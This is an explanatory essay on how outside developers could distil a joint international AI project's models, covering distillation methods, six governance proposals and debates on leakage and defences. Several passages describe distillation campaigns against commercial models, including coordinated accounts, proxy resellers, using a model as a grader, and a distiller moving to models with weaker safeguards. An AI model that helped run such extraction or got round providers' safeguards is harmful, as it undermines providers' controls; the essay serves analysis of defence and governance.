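# Distillation of a joint international AI project's models by outside developers

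## The access question and how distillation works

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have a group of states build the most capable models together and share access with members, and in some versions with non-members too. Anyone who can question a model can save its answers and train another model on them, which researchers call distillation, so a project that gives wide access may help others build rival models. No such project exists yet, so it is uncertain how much capability would leak this way, how far the project could prevent it, and how much harm the loss would do. The evidence comes from private companies that sell access to their models, and any conclusion about a project run by states has to be inferred from it.

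A joint project is an organisation that several states set up to develop the most advanced AI models together. An outside developer is a company, laboratory or state body that trains its own models and has no part in the joint project. It may be based in a member state. Leakage is the capability that an outside developer's model gains from the joint project's outputs in breach of the project's rules.

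A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Companies that want to keep control hold the weights on computers they own or rent and offer an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends a request and gets an answer back. A request together with its answer is called an exchange. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many recent models also write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Customers rarely see the full trace because the big commercial APIs return only a summary of it (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

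### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small model to behave like a large model, or a collection of models, that was too slow to offer to many users. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

Their models were classifiers. Given an image, such a model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

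$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, increasing those of the unlikely labels. These probabilities carry information that the correct answer alone lacks. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a model may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW showing a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. A student that has to reproduce those ratios learns something about which things resemble each other.

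So the student trains on the teacher's probabilities at a raised temperature, with a smaller term for the true label where someone knows it. Writing $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$L = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log q_y^{(1)}$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\lambda$ is a weight that worked best when fairly low. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the first term's effect on training, so without it, changing $T$ would shift the balance between the terms.

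On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained on the true labels alone and 74 when it also trained to match the teacher's outputs. The teacher itself made 67. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images on which the student trained to match the teacher. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, although it had never trained on one. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

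### Training on text alone

A language model is also a classifier, in that at every position in a text it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. One can therefore apply the same loss position by position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for machine translation and called it word-level distillation. They then tried something cruder. In principle the student should match the teacher's probabilities over whole answers:

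$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{a} p(a \mid x)\, \log q(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and the sum runs over every possible answer $a$, which is far too many to compute. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with one answer $\hat a$, the best that a search through the teacher's likely outputs turned up:

$$L_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log q(\hat a \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log q(\hat a_t \mid x, \hat a_{<t})$$

The single-answer approximation beat the word-level method on English-to-German translation and roughly equalled it on Thai to English. It did so even though, in English to German, the single answer carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

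The method has three steps: train a teacher, run it on a set of inputs and save its answers, then train the student on the saved pairs as if a person had written the answers. The last step is the important one for the access question because it requires only a file of text, and nothing from inside the teacher.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls distillation white-box when the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and black-box when only text is available. Users of a commercial API are normally limited to black-box distillation. The paper identifies two obstacles to matching the teacher's probabilities. The provider of a proprietary model generally returns only the generated text. Two developers also often split text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities would not line up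 with the student's even if they were available.

Some APIs can return more than text. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option to return the log probability of each token in the visible answer, though support for options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. An archived guide, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), describes a setting that adds up to five likely alternatives at each position. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so developers see probabilities for only a small fraction of them, whereas Hinton and colleagues had the full distribution.

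A student that trains on a teacher's text also has to absorb the teacher's decisions and style together, though the student's developer might prefer to have them separately. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a 2026 paper on models that operate websites, distinguishes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its phrasing and tone.

### One question from request to update

Suppose an outside developer wants a model that is better at mathematics. In one of its prompts, the developer's software asks the teacher through the API how many divisors 72 has and tells it to show the working. The teacher produces a reasoning trace, which the provider either withholds or returns as a summary, and then an answer: 72 is 2³ × 3², and a divisor can contain the factor 2 from zero to three times and the factor 3 from zero to two times, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 divisors. The developer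 saves the question and the answer as one exchange.

Training comes later and needs no contact with the teacher. The developer's software splits the exchange into tokens and trains the student to predict each token of the answer from the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. It computes the loss only on the answer. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this masking of the question as part of the standard method.

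Just after "so there are", the teacher wrote "4". A weak student may tend to multiply the exponents, 3 × 2, and get 6, so it would favor "3" here. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to "3", 0.3 to "12" and 0.2 to "4" (invented numbers, with every other token left out). The loss at this position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The pull on each token's score is the target minus the student's probability, which is +0.8 for "4", −0.5 for "3" and −0.3 for "12". If one update moved the scores by half those amounts, the probability of "4" would rise from 0.20 to about 0.32 and the loss would fall to about 1.15. Real updates change the weights rather than the scores, in much smaller steps, and average over many exchanges. Chi and colleagues collected answers to 200,000 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained on them three times in batches of 256, or roughly 2,400 updates.

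The same position shows what information text-only distillation loses. "So there are 12 divisors" would also have been a good continuation, and the teacher might have given "12" a probability of 0.09 and "3" only 0.01. A student with access to those numbers would learn that "12" is acceptable and "3" is a mistake. With text alone, the target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for everything else, so distillation reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Asking the teacher the same question many times recovers some of the lost information, since "12" would appear in some of the answers, but each repetition requires another exchange.

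### The teacher as grader and task writer

Copying answers has a known weakness. During training the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it must continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that errors in early tokens then spread to later ones, and that the student was trained only on good answers, never on its own bad ones.

Reinforcement learning deals with this by having the student make its own attempts and adjusting it towards those that score well. Suppose the student tries the divisor question four times and gets 6, 12, 6 and 6. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts that average from each score, so training makes the correct attempt more likely with a strength of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a strength of 0.25.

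A short program can check for the number 12, but no program can easily check whether an explanation is clear or a legal argument holds up. For tasks like these, a developer can send the student's attempts to a stronger model with a marking scheme and train the student on the marks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests of this kind, which used its model Claude as the source of reward, in traffic that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. To get more detailed feedback than a mark, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, ask a closed teacher for written comments. A second model that sees the comments then turns them into a detailed training signal on the student's own attempt. Chi and colleagues train a separate network to tell the teacher's saved answers from the student's, and reward the student when its answers score as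 the teacher's would, so the teacher doesn't have to grade anything.

A teacher can also write the tasks. Reinforcement learning needs many problems that are hard enough to be useful and have checkable results. In the divisor example, the developer might ask the teacher for a thousand harder counting problems, each with a program that tests the answer. The student would then learn by solving the problems, without imitating the teacher's text. Anthropic says the campaigns it found had two aims: to collect answers to train on and to produce tens of thousands of such tasks.

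Sources disagree on whether all of this counts as distillation. Javaheri and colleagues say that using a closed model as a source of reward can improve a rival model without distillation, while Anthropic counts it among distillation attacks. The broader definition seems better for the access question, since the student trains on marks and tasks that the teacher produces. It also means a joint project would have to guard more than its model's reasoning trace. A mark can be a single digit, so hiding the trace would do little to stop an outside developer from using the project's model to grade the student's answers. This is an inference from how grading works, and no one has tested it on such a project.

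### Theft, software and permission

Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, though both can give a rival a strong model. Someone who copies the weights has the model itself, at full strength, and never needs to contact the provider again. Distillation produces a different model, of whatever size and design the developer chooses, that behaves like the teacher to some degree. This is possible because, as Hinton and colleagues put it, one can think of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead of as a particular set of numbers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) rejects exact reproduction of the teacher's answers as a measure of success, since a model's text is partly random and depends on the settings for choosing each token. The result depends partly on how many outputs the outside developer can collect and how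 much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models.

A joint project would need to defend against distillation in a different place from weight theft. Guarded buildings and locked-down servers protect weights, but they do not stop distillation, which goes through the service that the project exists to provide. However, every request to that service reaches the project's own computers, where staff can count, inspect or refuse it. They would have no such control over a thief with a copy of the weights.

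Ordinary use of a model to write software is different again, because the student never trains on the model's answers. If an outside developer's engineers ask a model to fix the program that runs their training, the answer only becomes part of that program. The help may still be very valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the Chinese company Alibaba's use of Claude to build internal infrastructure and research model designs, and lists this separately as going beyond distillation. The same list includes help with reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model attempts its tasks. These are a borderline case, because a task and its automatic checker are training material, unlike the code that schedules training runs.

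Permitted and forbidden distillation may use identical training, down to the loss function. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and they can use the teacher's full probabilities because they hold the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as authorised distillation, along with distillation from openly released models whose licences allow it. Paying customers can have permission too. For example, OpenAI's API has a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's own distillation product. A joint project could likewise let a hospital system in a member state distil a small medical model from its large one while forbidding a nearby commercial laboratory to do the same. If the laboratory did so anyway, its gain would be leakage, but the hospital system's would not.

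## What proposed joint projects would offer outsiders

A developer can distil a model only if it can query it, directly or through someone else. So how much outsiders could distil from a joint project's models depends on who can use those models and on who outside the project could still train a strong model. Six published plans are specific enough to compare on both points.

Outside developers would fall into three groups. Companies in member states might be barred by the project's rules from the largest training runs, but they would still have staff, customers and a reason to catch up. National laboratories that train models for a member government's own use might continue alongside the joint project because the government doesn't want to depend on it. Developers in non-member states could range from a friendly country's start-up to a rival power's military institute.

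### The "Intelsat for AGI" draft

The most concrete plan is in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He proposes an organisation to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later as investors.

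The full text, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, ends with a draft treaty in plain English. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP). They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any serious degree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of that threshold. MacAskill's summary of the plan is stricter than the treaty text, because members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Depending on which version the founders adopted, a company in a member state could do frontier training only with approval and oversight, or not at all. The draft treaty would not restrict training below the threshold.

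Countries that stay out can still be "in good standing" if they have verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission and have not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive action against members. They may buy API access to the models that the organisation chooses to open and trade for new products that AI has helped to develop, and they also get a share of the profits. Countries that fail either condition lose all of these benefits, and members cut them out of any trade related to AI.

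Members get whatever non-members in good standing get, plus votes, returns on their investment and the right to buy the most advanced chips. The draft does not promise members a better model, and a company in Germany would have the same entitlement to API access as one in a non-member state in good standing. The German company could also buy the hardware to train a student model on the API's outputs, which probably matters more to a would-be distiller than a slightly better teacher model.

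Neither condition for good standing concerns what a country does with the answers it buys. Suppose a national laboratory in a non-member state paid for millions of exchanges and used them to train a student below the threshold. On the text as written, its country would stay in good standing. Members might call this "aggressive action", but the draft leaves the term undefined. (Whether a compute threshold would still hold back capability in such a case is a separate problem.)

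Removing a country's good standing would also take a broad vote. Like deploying a model or releasing its weights, it counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Votes follow equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. If every share carried a vote, the United States could block a removal but could not approve one alone. All nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough to approve one. Forethought, the research organisation that published the plan, says this is deliberate, so that other countries would have real influence over a few decisions while the United States ran the project day to day.

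MacAskill's protection for the models is aimed at theft. The project would have to be secure against state-level cyberattacks. It would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, for example through a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In practice a project would probably split the short key that unlocks the weights, since the weights themselves are enormous. It would hide the key $s$ in a curve with otherwise random coefficients,

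$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

and give founder number $i$ the value $f(i)$. Any $k$ founders can reconstruct the curve and read off $s = f(0)$, but fewer than $k$ cannot. With $k = 2$ the curve is a straight line. If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, the first founder holds 10 and the second holds 13. Together they can draw the line back to 7, whereas the first founder alone has one point, through which a line to any key could pass. Real systems do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share gives nothing away.

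Secret sharing would split the model's key among the founders, so no single founder could take the model. But the project has to reassemble the key before the model can answer anyone, so secret sharing does nothing to prevent distillation.

MacAskill wants non-members to benefit so that they have less reason to steal weights, race or threaten the project. API access is one of those benefits, so closing the API to countries suspected of distillation would give them more reason to steal the weights.

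Forethought did discuss technology diffusion with readers. A reply under *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a companion piece, proposes limited membership, strict information security for contractors and members, and splitting the weights among founders. It adds that countries inside a joint project would have less incentive to build frontier models themselves. These measures would protect weights and research methods, and with less incentive to build their own models, fewer members would want to distill the project's, but a customer could still train on outputs. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the omission of distillation may mean little. A ban on distillation would be easy to add as a third condition for good standing, but compliance would be much harder to verify.

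### Who could still train large models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the tightest restrictions on outsiders. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The paper suggests banning other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold and well below what was used to train GPT-4. Signatory states would make cloud companies block larger runs, and would deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The threshold would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The ban would also cover national laboratories. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

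Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies that would concentrate AI training in the partnership without banning it elsewhere. If a pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a set period. Private companies and national projects could join. Companies that stayed out could build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones. The partnership could later pass its older chips to licensed bodies in member states. Outsiders would be limited by a shortage of hardware, so a company that trained a small student model on the partnership's answers would break no rule about training, although it might break the partnership's terms of use.

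*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines four possible institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it, particularly to societies that private companies serve badly. It would not itself stop anyone from training a model. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership and access as a reward for joining a separate agreement, perhaps one that tightens regulation or restricts military AI. That agreement would determine what a company or national laboratory could still train.

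Two more recent plans are meant to help their members catch up with American and Chinese companies, and would leave others free to train their own models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European institution, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among its founders, that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling the resources of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Companies in the member countries could concentrate on adapting the shared models and building products.

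Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The outside developers with the most computing power would probably be ahead of either joint project, and would have little to gain from distilling its models unless it led in some particular area. Both plans hope to lead in reliability and trustworthiness. Smaller companies behind the project would have more to gain. Both plans also cite DeepSeek as evidence that a developer can approach the frontier on limited resources. If DeepSeek made some of that progress by training on American models' outputs, as Anthropic alleges, then a joint project should also worry that developers behind it could do the same with its models.

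### Who could use the models

MAGIC would give outsiders almost nothing to distil at first. Its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and its staff would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory states. Members would initially receive the results of narrow scientific systems, such as medical discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine member states deploying general-purpose systems later, once the consortium judges them safe enough. If people could ask those systems open-ended questions, the systems would be as exposed to distillation as any other provider's.

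Petropoulos and colleagues propose tightening access as models become more dangerous. The institution would publish its models openly until that became too risky, then license the weights to qualified companies, which could build products and sell access through their own APIs. For models that raise extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and answer requests itself. Access would also depend on membership. Full members could use the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would be limited to lower-security work, such as products that run in the cloud. The institution could refuse a company from a full-member country because of its ties to an untrusted government, and could admit businesses and universities from non-member countries to particular programmes under strict security rules.

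Belfield proposes either a central API for users in all participating countries or a system of licensed bodies, public or private. Under the second option, the partnership would securely transfer the weights to those bodies, which would adapt the model and run an API for their own country. The United States would have the first and greatest access, as with the F-35 fighter programme. The partnership would exclude adversaries, especially China, and Belfield leaves open what other non-member states would get.

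Abecassis and colleagues propose guaranteed, cheap access to the models for members' companies. They leave the form of access to the project's founders, who could license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. They assume licensing for illustration and suggest that a member's access could grow with its contribution.

Licensing the weights would make distillation easier than offering an API. A company that holds the weights can train a student model on the original's full output probabilities as well as its text, and can generate as many answers as its computers allow. A licence could forbid this and inspectors could look for it, but the project's staff would not routinely see the company's requests to the model. The three plans that mention licensing do not discuss this, so it is an inference from how distillation works.

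The table shows what each kind of outside developer would get. The plans rarely mention national laboratories specifically, so much of that column is inferred from the general rules.

| Plan | Companies in member states | National laboratories of members | Developers in non-member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Vetted results, perhaps general models later; training only below 10²⁴ FLOP | Same limit and same results | No promised access; chip export controls |
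| Frontier AI Collaborative | Partnerships and affordable access; training depends on any linked agreement | Probably access through their government | Might gain access by joining the agreement; it may exclude states with non-peaceful aims |
| Intelsat for AGI | API to opened models; advanced chips; approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP | Same access and same limit | API to opened models if the country is in good standing, otherwise nothing |
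| CERN for AI | Open models, licensed weights or direct service, by risk; possible refusal over foreign ties; free to train | Upper-tier models for full members; free to train | Open models; selected programmes under security rules |
| Allied partnership | Central or national API, or weights under licence; newest chips go to the partnership | Could hold weights as licensed public agencies; national projects could merge into the partnership | None for adversaries; undecided for others |
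| Bridge-power blueprint | Guaranteed cheap access, probably by licence; free to train | Probably access in line with the country's contribution; free to train | Only what the founders decide to release or sell |

Companies in member states look best placed to distil the project's models under most of these plans. They would have the widest access, often the hardware, and, under the more restrictive plans, a commercial grievance. A project that treated leakage mainly as a threat from foreign rivals could miss much of it. Member governments could, however, take their own companies to court, which is much harder to do to a laboratory in a hostile state.

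### Training on outputs in the other plans

Only Ho and colleagues raise the problem directly. In a footnote on the spread of dangerous technology, they say that broadly deployed models may be difficult to protect from imitation. They also say that participants in a separate institution for safety research might clone a company's model through its outputs, and they cite Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers trained on answers from an OpenAI model.

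Their remedies are fairly general: restrict membership, compartmentalise information and structure access to the models. They note, for instance, that researchers can design tests for dangerous capabilities through an API, while those who study a model's internals need the weights but might manage with an older model. That would help protect the newest weights, but it would not stop a researcher with API access from saving the model's answers. Ho and colleagues propose the Collaborative partly because private companies restrict access to prevent imitation, which can block socially valuable uses. But deeper access would also make imitation easier, and they leave open whether the Collaborative could strike a workable balance.

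The access and security provisions in the other four plans contain no rule about training on outputs, though some come close. Hausenloy and colleagues worry about methods leaking, because a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest models elsewhere much stronger. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow expulsion for unauthorised technology transfer, which could cover distillation if the members defined it that way. But expulsion punishes a state, and the offender might be a company acting without its government's knowledge. Belfield would have inspectors check that licensed bodies do not copy the model or give it dangerous abilities through further training. Those checks would not catch a licensed body's customer who was quietly collecting the model's answers. Abecassis and colleagues call for agreements on shared trade secrets, but a distiller can gain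 capability without learning the teacher model's secrets.

### Official initiatives in 2026

Governments took several steps towards shared AI in 2026, but no joint project is operating yet. Most of the steps involve shared computing power or narrower technology. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU invited bids for seven large computing centres in July. Krempl's *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (2026) describes a programme in which 19 EU countries aim to direct more than €10 billion to industrial AI. Constantin's *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (2026) reports that the physics laboratory CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent in October to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions. Other physicists might find such a model worth copying, but it would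 be of little use to a developer who wants a general-purpose rival.

The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the Élysée announced on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries support it. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, with more than €1 billion in initial funding. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues think a CERN for AI would need.

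The computing power is modest too. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, puts it at 100 million hours of AI-chip time a year, equivalent to roughly 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100, together they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Newer chips would do better, but on this estimate EFAI could use a full year's computing power on one model and reach only a seventh of MacAskill's threshold. Le Fil IA also calls the laboratory open. If that means it will publish its models' weights, outside developers could download and run the models, and would not need to distil them through an API.

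## Three views on whether shared access leaks capability

Views differ on how much capability leaks when a developer keeps its model's weights private and only answers requests. Some researchers think every useful service leaks capability. Anthropic and three US security agencies think a provider can make leakage slow and expensive by combining many controls. China's government and some builders of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) think AI companies exaggerate the problem, or that wider diffusion is a good thing. These arguments are all about private companies, mostly American ones with Chinese rivals, so any conclusion about a joint project is an inference.

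### Useful access always leaks

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An answer is useful because it contains the information that solves the customer's problem.
2. A student model that trains on the answer learns from the same information.
3. A single request does not reveal what the customer will do with the answer.
4. So a provider that judges requests one at a time cannot keep the information from distillers without keeping it from everyone else.

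Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher might want for a paper and a developer might want for training a model. Leaving out steps would make it less useful to both. The student model also doesn't need a faithful copy of the teacher's working. It only needs enough help to solve some problems that were previously beyond it, because reinforcement learning can then teach it to solve them reliably.

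In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) turns this into a condition on answers that the provider alters before sending. If the altered answers are correct whenever the teacher's originals are, and convey about the same information, a student trained on them should end up about as good as one trained on the originals. This held for paraphrased answers in Jiang's tests, but the tests used a single teacher and student from the same model family. Jiang calls the rule an empirical observation, not an impossibility proof.

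One could object that a person needs a correct result and working that makes sense, whereas a student model learns from patterns in the exact wording, so a provider could perhaps spoil the patterns and keep the meaning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report doing this without making the teacher model any worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics.

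Javaheri and colleagues reply that such patterns are brittle and that distillers can train further. When they tested an older defence of this kind, its effect on a small student disappeared after reinforcement learning, except at strengths that also ruined the teacher. They did not test the two newer methods, so for those the reply is only a prediction. The verdict on a defence also depends on what one assumes about the distiller, such as how many requests it can make and how many different prompts it has, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

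Javaheri and colleagues limit their claim in two ways. A provider can sensibly refuse a whole dangerous subject, such as hacking, and accept the loss to honest users. It may also be able to recognise distillation from many related requests, even though a single request doesn't reveal it.

Their case also rests partly on competition, because they expect customers to prefer a better model with weak defences to a well-defended model that is harder to use. A joint project without an equal rival could withhold more from its answers and still keep its users, but it would then share less of the benefit it was set up to share.

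### From some leakage to catching up

Even if the argument is sound, it only establishes that something leaks. Whether an outside developer catches up depends on rates, as a simple model makes clear. Let $G$ be the gap between the project's best model and the developer's, measured in months of the project's progress. Each month the project moves one month ahead, the developer makes $g$ months of progress through its own work, and distillation closes a fraction $k$ of the remaining gap:

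$$\frac{dG}{dt} = 1 - g - kG$$

If $g$ is below 1 and $k$ is above 0, the gap settles at $(1-g)/k$. With invented values of $g = 0.6$ and $k = 0.1$, the developer settles 4 months behind. If controls cut $k$ to 0.02, it settles 20 months behind. With no leakage, the gap keeps growing. For a stronger developer with $g = 0.9$, the same controls only increase the gap from 1 month to 5.

The argument that useful access always leaks shows that $k$ is above zero, but not how large it is. Distillation alone may leave a gap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that copying the visible behaviour of a model trained by reinforcement learning works badly over long tasks. If a student goes wrong at 1% of steps and can't recover, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Further reinforcement learning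 can repair this, but the developer has to pay for it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models.

The model leaves out at least two things. First, a student can sometimes overtake its teacher. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Second, a constant gap may not be very reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because an outside developer that stays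 4 months behind still reaches that level 4 months later.

### Layered controls can keep leakage slow and expensive

Defenders of controls mostly accept that some answers will reach distillers. Their case is about cost:

1. To gain much, an outside developer needs a great many exchanges, concentrated on the skills it wants.
2. That volume leaves patterns across accounts, payments and timing, even when each request looks innocent.
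3. Different controls catch different tactics, so a distiller has to get past all of them and keep doing so.
4. The provider therefore doesn't need to stop every exchange. It needs to make distillation slow and costly enough that distillers stay well behind or give up.

Anthropic illustrates the second step with a prompt that any business might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, the requests look like an attempt to collect training data. One request does not reveal its purpose, but the provider can partly overcome this by examining many requests together.

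In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI advise companies to look for suspicious behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and to compare evidence with other model companies, cloud platforms and resellers.

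Wildeford and Bearman (2026), in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, would add identity checks for heavy users, lawsuits against proxy resellers (services that resell access through accounts that hide the real user) and government sanctions on the distillers. They argue that the distillation campaigns went ahead because the distillers expected to lose very little compared with the value of the data. They concede that how much capability a model gains through distillation is unclear and disputed, but think that detecting campaigns without punishing anyone invites escalation even if the low estimates are right.

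There is some evidence that strong controls can change a distiller's behaviour. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. So the controls protected one model partly by sending the distiller elsewhere. If a joint project had the only model at its level, distillers would have more reason to persist because there would be no easier target.

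The most serious objection is that distillers can get exchanges produced by real customers, which don't look suspicious. Anthropic describes proxy resellers that save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to laboratories. Those customers are writing software or analysing data for their own purposes, so their prompts may lack the repetition that reveals a campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy business use can also produce some of the same signals as distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that companies have so far recognised campaigns only in hindsight. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came after it announced its countermeasures in February 2026.

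In reply, defenders of controls can point out that a reseller still has to keep thousands of accounts active, and that a provider can look for signs of resale without knowing who buys the transcripts. Anthropic says it can require users to prove their identity when it sees such signs, and that it tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. It has also kept adding defences, so past campaigns are an imperfect guide to what its current defences could stop. On the public evidence, controls raise the cost of distillation and divert some of it, but it's much less clear that they can keep a determined and well-funded developer far behind.

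A joint project's member governments could verify identities and prosecute resellers more easily than a company can. But secretly altering answers could be harder for the project. If a treaty entitles a country's hospitals to access and the project mistakes one for a distiller, the hospital may receive subtly worse answers without knowing it, and its government would have good reason to complain.

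### Strong developers do most of the work themselves

Some AI researchers think the whole dispute overstates what distillation contributes:

1. A stronger model's answers mainly give a student a starting point.
2. The larger gains now come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which its developer has to pay for.
3. A capable developer can get a starting point in other ways, for instance by paying experts to write out solutions.
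4. So losing access to the stronger model would slow a capable developer only a little.

In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) makes this case from experience training models at the AI company Zyphra. Beren says Western companies also distil, but from people, by paying mathematicians and doctors to solve problems and record their reasoning. Chinese companies prefer models because they are cheaper and easier to manage, even though China has plenty of experts who could do the job. DeepSeek also trained one reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples, though the result was less efficient and a little odd. Beren thinks the hard part is building varied tasks that the student model can't cheat on and checkers that mark them reliably.

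Lambert sees a larger but uneven benefit. A developer new to an area can gain a lot quickly from a frontier model's answers. But fitting another model's outputs into training is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make the student worse. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

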